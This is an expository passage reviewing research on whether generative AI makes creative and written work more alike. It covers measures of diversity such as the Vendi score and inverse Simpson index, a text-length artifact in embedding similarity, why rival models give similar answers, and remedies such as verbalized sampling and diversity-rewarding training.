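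Raghavan proves that the pattern holds for any number of makers and kinds of work. Adding makers, or increasing the penalty for similarity, produces more variety, but never more than would be best for everyone together. The total value is always at least half of the maximum possible. The proofs assume that a user can make a tool's most common answers more or less frequent by changing the prompt or settings, but cannot change how the answers rank by frequency. Raghavan tested the predictions by having six small language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S and lose out if someone else gives the same answer. With more players, the best strategy was to make the models' answers more random. The best model for a single player gave a valid answer 92% of the time, but under stronger competition it did worse than a model that was right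 only 68% of the time but had a wider stock of good answers.

Competition solves the original problem only if makers bear enough of the loss they cause. In the example with a hundred people, each use gives the maker a gain of 1 and the group a loss of 2, so makers would have to bear at least half of the total loss before harmful use stopped benefiting them. One experiment suggests that competition may help without fully restoring variety. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, paid some AI users for originality and others for technical quality. The first group wrote more varied product pitches than the second, but less varied ones than people writing without AI.

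Competition doesn't encourage variety when creators lose nothing by making similar work. Few people would skip a forum post because its cartoon resembles the one on another post. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. A teacher loses nothing if a class across town gets the same problems, unless someone posts the answers online.

Competition may also fail to help people with unusual tastes. If the less popular kind of work in Raghavan's example were worth 1 instead of 2, both makers would stick to the popular kind, because splitting its value would still give each of them 1.5. Nobody would have a reason to make the less popular kind until there was a fourth maker.

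Having more rivals doesn't always lead to more variety, either. In 1996 a new law allowed American companies to own more radio stations in the same city, and many stations changed hands. Berry and Waldfogel, in *Mergers, Station Entry, and Programming Variety in Radio Broadcasting*, compared 243 local markets in 1993 and 1997 and found that concentrated ownership led fewer new stations to enter but increased programme variety. A company gains little from having two of its stations compete for the same listeners, and it may spread them across neighbouring formats to leave no gap for a newcomer. Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, found no such increase among music stations. Companies moved their own stations apart but closer to other companies' stations, so overall variety stayed about the same. If Berry and Waldfogel are right, a large publisher might have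 more reason to keep its list varied than a thousand self-published authors who can't see one another's plans.

Even when competition works well, it gives people a reason to avoid only the losses that reduce their own income. Raghavan acknowledges that some of the value of variety may go to people who never pay the makers. AI developers, for instance, benefit from the variety of the public web when they train models on it. The people who wrote the pages get no share of that benefit, so they have no reason to keep their work varied for the developers' sake. Future artists also have no way to reward today's musicians for trying something odd.

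## How variety in a body of work is measured

Researchers must choose a measure of variety before they can test whether works are becoming more alike, and two reasonable measures can give conflicting results for the same collection.

### Counting styles

Suppose a critic sorts a hundred fantasy covers into ten styles and finds ten covers in each. The critic could simply count the styles. Ecologists, who have the same problem with species, often prefer a number that also reflects how evenly the members fall into the different kinds. One such number is the inverse Simpson index. If *p_i* is the share of covers in style *i*, the effective number of styles is

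*D* = 1 / Σ *p_i*²

The sum of the squared proportions is the chance that two covers picked at random have the same style. With ten equally common styles, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so its reciprocal, *D*, is 10.

Suppose a collection has 100 covers, ten in each of ten styles, and someone uses an image generator to add 200 covers in one of those styles, castles. That style now has 210 of the 300 covers, a share of 0.7, and each of the other nine has a share of 1/30. The squared shares add up to 0.7² + 9 × (1/30)² = 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.5. The effective number of styles is 1 divided by this sum, so it falls from 10 to 2, although every earlier cover still exists.

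| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of covers | 100 | 300 |
| Number of distinct styles | 10 | 10 |
| Effective number of styles, counting every cover equally | 10 | 2 |
| Effective number of styles, weighting covers by views | 10 | 9.2 |

The last row assumes that the new covers attract a tenth of all views and that the old ones share the rest equally. Depending on the measure, the collection has tripled in size, kept all its styles, lost four fifths of its variety, or hardly changed. Someone who picks covers at random will mostly see castles, while someone who looks only at popular covers may not notice the new ones. Culture-level effects concern what people pay attention to as well as what they make, so a study should ideally report variety both with and without weighting by attention. Sales or viewing records can supply the weights.

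The inverse Simpson index depends on the critic's categories and ignores how different the styles are from one another. Ten kinds of castle would score the same as ten styles with nothing in common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an older division of diversity into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the items fall into them) and disparity (how different the kinds are). The index covers only variety and balance.

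### Comparing works directly

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that Doshi and Hauser used to compare stories, let a researcher compare works without sorting them into styles. The neural network that produces them is called an encoder. Each list works like an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions, and works with similar content should get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For *n* works with embeddings *x*₁ to *x_n*, the average pairwise cosine similarity is

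*S* = Σ cos(*x_i*, *x_j*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), summing over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*

A rise in *S* suggests homogenisation. Doshi and Hauser's similarity score is a close relative of this measure.

Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that the average difference between works becomes less sensitive as a collection gets more diverse. In a collection of *k* equal groups, with identical works inside each group and unrelated works in different groups, the average difference between two works is about 1 − 1/*k*. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from twenty to forty raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975. The Vendi score doubles in both cases.

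To compute the Vendi score, a researcher puts the similarities between all pairs of works into an *n* × *n* table, divides every entry by *n* and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_*n*. These are numbers that add up to 1 and show, roughly, how much of the collection lies along each independent direction. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λ_*i* ln λ_*i*)

The score equals *n* if all *n* works are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. For two works with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Two works with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.75 works, and two with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.22.

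If covers in the same style count as identical and covers in different styles as unrelated, the enlarged collection has a Vendi score of 3.6, compared with an inverse Simpson index of 2. Both measures belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to rare kinds. Order 0 counts every style equally and gives 10, order 1 (the Vendi score) gives 3.6, and order 2 (the inverse Simpson index) gives 2. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the family to works that are partly similar. Friedman and Dieng also describe a version of the Vendi score that weights each item, which researchers could use with audience shares.

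Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each series of five sets, they varied one component of diversity: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were divided among them, or how widely the topics were spread across unrelated fields. They then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did poorly on real sentences, and they advise against using it. Graph entropy did best overall, and the Vendi score was their second choice. None of the 21 measures responded to only one component, so a fall in any of these scores doesn't show which kind of variety has declined. The test covered only single sentences, and the ranking of measures might be different for whole stories or pictures.

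### Wording and sentence structure

Simpler measures look for repetition in the words themselves. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words in a collection by the total number of words. *N*-gram diversity does the same for sequences of one, two, three and four words and adds up the four ratios:

NGD = Σ (distinct *n*-word sequences / all *n*-word sequences), for *n* = 1 to 4

Self-BLEU scores each text by how many word sequences it shares with the others. A quicker method is to compress all the texts with an ordinary file-compression program and divide the original size by the compressed size. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a higher ratio means less variety.

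Texts can also repeat a structure without repeating any words. "The old keeper lit the lamp" and "A young sailor cut a rope" share no words, but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, verb, article, noun. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) replaces each word with its part of speech before compressing the text. Of the scores it compares on news summaries, this one showed the most differences between human and model writing. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) counts the share of texts that contain at least one frequently repeated sentence pattern.

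Longer texts look more repetitive on many of these scores. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full news articles had a compression ratio of 2.62, while their first three sentences had a ratio of 2.37. The same journalists wrote both, so the difference doesn't measure how varied their writing was.

### Departures that others take up

Shuffling the dates of the works would not change any of these measures. A culture's rate of innovation, however, depends on their order, because an innovation has to differ from what came before and influence what comes after.

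Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, measured both in more than 40,000 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament. They described each speech by the share it gave to each of 100 topics. The surprise of a speech with topic shares *s_i*, for a listener who expects shares *r_i*, is

KL(*s* | *r*) = Σ *s_i* log₂(*s_i* / *r_i*)

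A speech's novelty is its average surprise compared with a set number of earlier speeches, and its transience is its average surprise compared with the same number of later ones. Resonance is novelty minus transience.

Suppose stories have only two topics, the sea and crime, and past stories split evenly between them. A new story that is 90% about the sea has a novelty of 0.53. If later stories also split evenly, its transience is 0.53 too, so its resonance is zero. If later stories are 80% about the sea, its transience is only about 0.05, so its resonance is 0.48.

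Robespierre's speeches scored high on both novelty and resonance. Some specialists in tax and church law introduced much new material that later speakers did not take up. Barron and colleagues note that these specialists may have lacked influence or settled their questions so well that everyone moved on. Low resonance is therefore weak evidence of failure. A high score is also weak evidence of influence, since two novelists may write similar books because both are responding to the same war.

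This measure comes closer than the others to what Farrell worries about, a shortage of surprises that later work builds on. But for novels or films, a researcher might have to wait a decade to see what later makers took up. *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (2026) adapts the method to stories that people and models write in turns, where the next turn arrives within minutes.

### When similarity scores measure length

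In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservative Reddit users had begun writing more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while progressive users had not. Several statistical designs supported the finding. In November, Liu (2026) concluded in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* that the finding was wrong. The similarity score had changed with the length of the conservative users' comments, which fell from an average of about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped falling.

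Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, explain why longer comments scored as more similar in an earlier study, whatever they were about. The study used DeBERTa, an encoder whose developers had not trained it to compare sentences. DeBERTa represents each comment as a vector, and its vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so two random comments have a cosine similarity of about 0.92. Each vector is an average over the comment's words, and more of what is distinctive averages out in a longer comment.

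To test how length affects measured similarity, Liu and Shu cut 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to various lengths. The average similarity was 0.904 at ten words and 0.968 at 150 words. This difference was eight times the size of the supposed effect of ChatGPT, even though the writers and topics were the same. In a second test, they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length from any group or month, so that only length could still matter. The resulting data reproduced 81% of the difference between the two political camps.

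Their correction sorts comments into five bands by length, computes similarity within each band and averages the five results. They combine it with an encoder trained to compare sentences. When they applied both to all six million comments, the difference between the camps fell to nearly zero. A good encoder alone is not enough, because one of the two sentence encoders they tried was also sensitive to length.

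The problem can also arise when texts get longer. On two technical question-and-answer sites, answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release. The uncorrected score jumped as if the answers had become more alike, but the increase in length alone produced an equally large jump.

These results cast doubt mainly on studies that track embedding similarity over time while the length of the texts changes. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies of homogenisation or diversity, 12 of which compare different periods. They rated six of those 12 at medium or higher risk of this error, compared with four of the other 19. As far as they could verify, none of the 12 had adjusted the similarity score for length. A high rating means that the error could have occurred, and only a reanalysis can show whether it did.

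In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer than the others, but they were still more alike under all three encoders that Liu and Shu tried. With DeBERTa and a control for length, the effect was smaller and less certain. Another common correction misleadingly reversed the effect, making the AI-assisted stories appear less alike. It subtracts the average embedding from each story's embedding and then rescales the resulting vectors to the same length. AI-assisted stories are closer to the average, so little remains after the subtraction, and the rescaling magnifies noise.

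### Similar code, different methods

Works can become more alike in wording while their ideas stay as varied as before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, July 2026) separates the two by studying computer code. It covers 61,565 programs entered in 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, between 2019 and mid-2026.

The title refers to a programmers' joke. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers like to use 42, which is the answer to life, the universe and everything in Douglas Adams's novel. By May 2026, 91.9% of the entries that set such a number used 42. Before ChatGPT the share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month, and afterwards it rose by about 1.2. (The paper's text gives 0.92 for the later figure, but in its regression that is the increase in the monthly rise.)

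Burtch then compared entries within each contest using two measures. One uses the words and symbols in the code, and the other uses embeddings from an encoder trained to find code by what it does. To check that the measures differed as intended, Burtch wrote 25 test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. The first measure grouped the programs by naming, and the second by method.

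Burtch found that contest entries became more alike in wording after ChatGPT's release, but found no significant convergence in approach. The change was largest in routine parts, such as variable names and the code that loads data, and there was no significant change in which machine-learning algorithms people called. Burtch attributes this to contestants choosing a method themselves and leaving the routine parts to the AI.

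The evidence that approaches stayed varied is fairly good but not conclusive. The margin of error for Burtch's average distance is wide enough that approaches could have converged as fast as wording did. That measure also uses the subtract-and-stretch correction that failed on Doshi and Hauser's stories. Burtch's other measure, effective rank, is better evidence. It skips the stretching and counts the independent directions in which a contest's entries differ, much as the Vendi score does, and it showed no sign of a decline for approach. However, entries in contests with more AI use were somewhat more alike in approach, by about half as much as in wording.

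The data are code, so the results may not hold for art. Kaggle scores every entry against a clear target, and contestants gain by finding something their rivals missed. Wording also matters far more in a poem than variable names do in a program, so convergence in wording alone would be a serious loss for poetry.

### Trends from before generative AI

A culture may have been losing variety before generative AI, so a study of AI's effects has to account for earlier trends. In popular music these trends differ between measures, so each measure needs its own baseline. Serrà, Corral and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music*, found that over more than fifty years popular music had become more restricted in how one pitch follows another and more uniform in timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a trumpet. But *The Evolution of Popular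 Music* (2015) applies four measures of diversity to the American charts from 1960 to 2010 and finds no steady homogenisation. Parmer and Ahn (2019), in *Evolution of the Informational Complexity of Contemporary Western Music*, report that popular songs were no more alike in pitch or rhythm than fifty years earlier, though they had become more alike in loudness.

A simple comparison of averages before and after 2022 would blame AI for any decline that was already under way. Researchers often use an interrupted time series instead, which fits a line to the earlier data and looks for a jump or a bend at the release of ChatGPT:

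*y_t* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*Post_t* + β₃(*t* × *Post_t*)

In this equation, *t* is time in months from the release, and *Post_t* is 0 before it and 1 after it. β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the jump and β₃ is the change in trend. Trends change for many reasons, however, as the trend in the Reddit comments did when they stopped shrinking. Liu checked for this by treating each day from April 2019 to October 2025 as ChatGPT's release date. The difference between the camps at the real date ranked only at the 60th percentile, so it was not unusual. Liu did find that left-wing and right-wing commenters had become more alike, but this happened between 2019 and 2022.

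### Finding out who used AI

Using a release date to measure exposure to AI treats everyone as equally exposed. An AI detector can give a finer measure, but its errors can be large compared with the share of work that is AI-generated. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-generated essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI wrote 100 essays out of 10,000, the detector would flag 95 of those and 495 human essays, so only 16% of the flagged essays would be AI-generated. If AI wrote half of the essays, 95% of the flagged essays would be AI-generated.

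A researcher who needs only the overall share of AI text can correct for this. If the detector catches a proportion *t* of AI texts and wrongly flags a proportion *f* of human ones, then

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the example, this gives (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is correct. But the formula needs accurate error rates, and these vary with the type of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) finds that its detectors, set to allow 1% false alarms on standard test material, produced more on ordinary web pages. One choice of test data would also have put *t* at 0.90 instead of the better figure of 0.73, making AI text look about 20% rarer than it was. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), one freely available detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-generated.

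Texts written before ChatGPT are a good way to check AI detectors for false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests two detectors on old university applications and finds very few false alarms. With one detector, they became about ten times as common when the study also counted essays labelled as mixed and accepted less confident verdicts. The study could not estimate how many AI essays the detectors missed, because nobody knows which applicants used AI.

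Exposure to AI is hard to define when a work is partly human and partly AI. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) runs a detector on successive passages of each book and classifies the book as having substantial AI text if the detector flags more than a quarter of its passages. Under this definition, a novelist who takes every plot idea from a chatbot but writes every sentence personally would probably count as unexposed.

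Detection errors do the most harm when they correlate with variety. The false alarms on web pages clustered on particular sites, probably because the detector reacted to the sites' standard templates. A detector that mistakes formulaic human writing for AI would make a community of formulaic writers look like heavy users of AI. A study could then find that AI use is associated with sameness even if nobody in that community had used AI.

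### What existing studies lack

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) measures how much the complexity of writing varied between texts in each month. It covers 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts. The variation declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. Among the abstracts it had already been declining, and the decline became steeper.

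They also tested whether the rate of AI use in earlier months helped predict variation in later ones. It did for stories and abstracts, but not significantly for news. The test for stories used the previous 20 months of both series, which meant estimating many coefficients from 83 months of data.

| Study | Data before ChatGPT | Data after ChatGPT | Measure of AI use | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
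| Sourati and colleagues | 5 years | 1 to 2 years | AI detector | None |
| Liu | 4 years | 3 years | Mainly release dates | The other political camp, which could also use AI |
| Burtch | 4 years | 3.5 years | Classifier for AI-written comments in code | None without AI, only contests with less of it |
| Doshi and Hauser | None | One writing session | Known, because they assigned it | Writers without AI |

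The three studies of change over time have a baseline and allow for earlier trends. None has a comparison group that AI did not reach, so anything else that changed around the end of 2022 could account for part of their results. Burtch reports that the classifier wrongly flagged 1.7% of human programs and missed between 4% and 13% of programs written entirely by AI. It will miss more when people delete or rewrite the comments. The experiment, by contrast, can show that AI caused the similarity among its stories, but not what happens to a literature over ten years.

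Good comparison groups are hard to find and become harder to find as AI spreads. People who never use AI still read what it writes and may pick up its habits, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect. A language community that adopted AI late might serve as a comparison group for a few years, if someone first built a detector that worked in its language.

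## Why different AI models give similar outputs

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*). Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. People who used different companies' models would still have ended up with different metaphors if one company's models had kept producing rivers and another's glaciers. An explanation therefore has to cover both why a single model repeats itself and why models from rival companies repeat one another.

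### How tuning narrows a model's answers

In the first and longest stage of training, developers have a language model predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, adjusting it after each error. The result, called a base model, gives a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one partly at random. Prediction favours common phrases but doesn't by itself remove rare ones. If one writer in ten compares time to a glacier, a perfect predictor would also do so one time in ten.

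Much of the narrowing happens in post-training, when companies turn the base model into a chatbot. They usually train it first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on people's judgements of which answers are better. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these judgements favour typical text, because people like what is familiar and easy to read. The paper examined 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. Some of this may reflect differences in clarity rather than bias, since clear writing is often predictable.

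In their mathematical model, an answer *y* with base probability *p*(*y*) gets a score equal to its true quality plus α ln *p*(*y*), where α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Tuning raises the average score, minus a penalty of weight β for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, the tuned probability is then proportional to

*p*(*y*)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

The two estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, so that γ is 4, and a base model produces four equally good metaphors.

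| Metaphor for time | Base model | Tuned, γ = 2 | Tuned, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 40% | 53% | 72% |
| Thief | 30% | 30% | 23% |
| Weaver | 20% | 13% | 5% |
| Glacier | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Chance that two users get the same metaphor | 30% | 39% | 58% |

With these values, a rater scores the river only 0.17 points above the thief. But the river goes from four times as likely as the glacier to 256 times as likely. The exponent for a real chatbot could be quite different, partly because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

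They also measured the narrowing in successive versions of one model, Tulu 3, by having each version continue poems. On a scale where 100% means the poems are unrelated, variety roughly halved at each stage, from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after training on preferences. A bias in the preference data can't explain the first drop, which happened before the developers used that data. The first drop isn't inevitable either, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the examples.

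### What rival companies have in common

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that rival developers probably train many of the leading models on the same large collections of web pages, such as those derived from the public archive Common Crawl. They also use the same prediction task and similar tuning methods. Base models trained on similar text should give similar probabilities to the same outputs, and tuning then makes the most likely outputs even more likely in each model.

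Shared mistakes are a better sign of this overlap than shared correct answers, which accurate models would give anyway. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Companies keep most details of their training private, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the similarity comes from shared data, similar tuning, or training on other models' output.

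Users who keep the default settings also get the same setup. A developer typically sets the level of randomness and adds a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant", before the user's request. A few models also serve a great many people. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025, who sent over 2.5 billion messages a day. A chatbot that overuses river metaphors can therefore affect far more writing than a novelist with the same habit.

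### Originality and variety on creativity tests

In *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Wenger and Kenett measured originality and variety separately. They gave three standard tests to 22 models and 102 people. The Alternative Uses Task asks for creative uses of an everyday object, such as a fork. Forward Flow asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. The Divergent Association Task, which Doshi and Hauser also used, asks for ten unrelated words.

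The averages below come from the 2025 preprint *We're Different, We're the Same*. The comparison of variety uses only seven of the models, one from each developer, because including related models could exaggerate the similarity. Distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two sets of answers, so a lower distance means more similar answers.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between answers, models | Distance between answers, people |
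|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were about as original as the people, but their answers were much more alike than people's answers on every test. Liu and Shu's warning about text length applies to the first test, because a longer list of uses could look more similar to other lists. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the gap in similarity between models and people halved but didn't disappear. Length can't explain the gap on the last test, because every answer is a list of ten single words. Patel and colleagues cite other research in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of models' answers to that test.

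Using models from different companies hardly made the outputs more varied. In a further test with ten objects, five versions of Meta's Llama had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for models from different developers.

The default system prompt explains some of the similarity. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be bold and original and promised them $200 for the highest score, the average distance on the Alternative Uses Task rose from 0.459 to 0.576, about two fifths of the way to the human figure. Telling them to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come from giving the models any unusual instruction.

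### Answers to everyday requests

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

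Comparing these scores with the scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests overstates the excess similarity, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still a real excess of similarity. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

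Jiang and colleagues also did not measure how similar people's answers to these requests would be. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a group of people might make that comparison nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of them. For now, the evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's comes mainly from simpler tasks, such as the ones Wenger and Kenett used.

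### The trend since 2023

Models from different companies may be becoming more similar. Patel and colleagues gave the Alternative Uses Task and the same 100 everyday requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They then compared models from different providers that came out around the same time. On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest to below 0.40 among the latest. On the everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that a few large model families were not driving the result, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each family, and the trend was downward every time.

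This check doesn't rule out that newer models look more alike partly because they write longer lists. Patel and colleagues turned each full list of uses into one embedding and left tests of answer length to future work. They also collected only one answer from each model to each request. The small decline on everyday requests is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the large decline on a test with a fixed format.

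### Which subjects drop out

Tuning can make models mention some ideas less often, which a similarity score doesn't show. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked base models and their tuned versions for the best solution to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and 50 answers to each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. Tuned models mentioned renewable energy far more often than base models did, and social and political change or alternative economic systems much less often. In answers about poverty and homelessness, tuning shifted the solutions towards retraining and a universal basic income and away from reform of landlordship.

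Peter and colleagues found that the odds of an answer mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher for large tuned models than for small base models. They describe this as about 45 times more likely, but the probability increases by a smaller factor. If a small base model mentioned renewables in 10% of its answers, a large tuned model would mention them in about 83%. The comparison also combines the effects of tuning and size.

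Some of the narrowing may be deliberate or even useful. The tuned models gave more concise answers, which leave less room for secondary topics, and a question about the best solution calls for one answer. Stories have no single best subject, so there is less reason to want every model to choose the same one. The study doesn't test stories, but researchers could use its method to identify the settings or types of characters that tuning makes rare.

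### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results, so in the table of metaphors a temperature of 4 would exactly reverse an exponent of 4. But software applies the setting to one token at a time, and raising it makes nonsense more likely, along with unusual metaphors such as glaciers. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that when Wenger and Kenett raised the temperature, the answers became more varied but soon turned into gibberish.

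Another option is to give the model a persona. When Schaeffer and colleagues addressed models as "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés", effective rank, one of the measures Burtch used, rose from 44 to 120. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. Yet the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test the quality of the metaphors. *IDEAFix* (2026) finds that creative prompts can make individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still converge, largely on digital technology. Wan and Kalman's ten characters did better, but they differed from one another, whereas a single poet persona may become a new default.

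Users can also get more varied answers by asking a model for five at once, with a probability for each, a method Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling. When asked directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye," one model wrote three in a row about a woman named Elara vanishing from her bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing in mid-song. Across creative tasks, the method increased measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

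People also saw more variety. Their ratings of dissimilarity, on a four-point scale, rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for pairs of jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for pairs of poems. Asking for five jokes without probabilities was enough to raise the rating to 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise finds that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for all possible answers, or worse. An AI judge also rated outputs from the basic form of verbalized sampling somewhat lower in quality, though the drop was smaller for larger models.

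Developers can instead reward variety during training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method in which a model writes eight answers to each prompt. A classifier identifies which answers mean the same thing, and each answer's reward is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it. A good answer that means the same as nearly all the others therefore earns little reward.

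| Llama model | Distinct answers, smaller model | Quality win rate, smaller model | Distinct answers, larger model | Quality win rate, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Rewarded for quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Rewarded for both (DARLING) | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

By these measures, the added variety did not reduce quality, although an earlier method, DivPO, left the smaller model with 4.34 distinct answers but a lower win rate (43.5%) than training for quality alone. Before DARLING, the larger model recommended Amazon in all four tries to someone shopping for a leather wallet. Afterward, it named three different shops in four tries. But AI models also judged the quality, and they may favor conventional answers as much as the human raters did. DARLING also compares a model's answers only with one another.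 If every company used it, two users would get the same answer less often, but switching to another company's model might still add little variety.

### Similar models and similar people

None of these experiments measures how varied a culture is. They give every model the same short request, while a novelist might supply three chapters and a list of characters. They also don't record how many people make the same request or what people do with the answers. Wenger and Kenett tested only verbal tasks, and their results may not hold for pictures or music.

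Forecasting provides one test of whether similar models make people more similar. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three companies' models estimate the chances of 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure partly reflects the events themselves, since a surprising result makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spiro also found that, on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out, the combined forecasts of people on the site Metaculus had moved towards the models' estimates, but no more than one would expect from people learning what was going to happen.

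The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also used the first forecasts recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for two months. The people on Metaculus were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. A writer choosing a metaphor may be easier to influence because, unlike a forecaster, the writer doesn't eventually find out whether the choice was right.

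## How model suggestions change what people make

Similar models lead to similar works only if people keep what the models suggest. A writer can ignore a suggestion, rework it or paste it in whole, and that choice affects how much the finished work resembles the model's usual output.

After reading one idea for a story, people tend to think of others close to it, which psychologists call anchoring or fixation. Suggested wording is also hard to resist, because accepting a phrase takes one keystroke and finding a better one takes thought. A writer who starts with a blank page has to decide on every sentence, while one who starts with a complete draft reconsiders only the sentences that look wrong, which rarely include dull but competent ones.

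### Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Whenever they paused, 65 randomly chosen participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing Tab, while the others wrote without suggestions.

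The writers rejected nearly nine in ten suggestions, usually by continuing to type within half a second. Even so, accepted suggestions made up about 53% of the text in the Indians' pieces and 42% in the Americans'. With suggestions, the Indians finished a piece in three minutes instead of more than four and a half, and the Americans saved over a minute.

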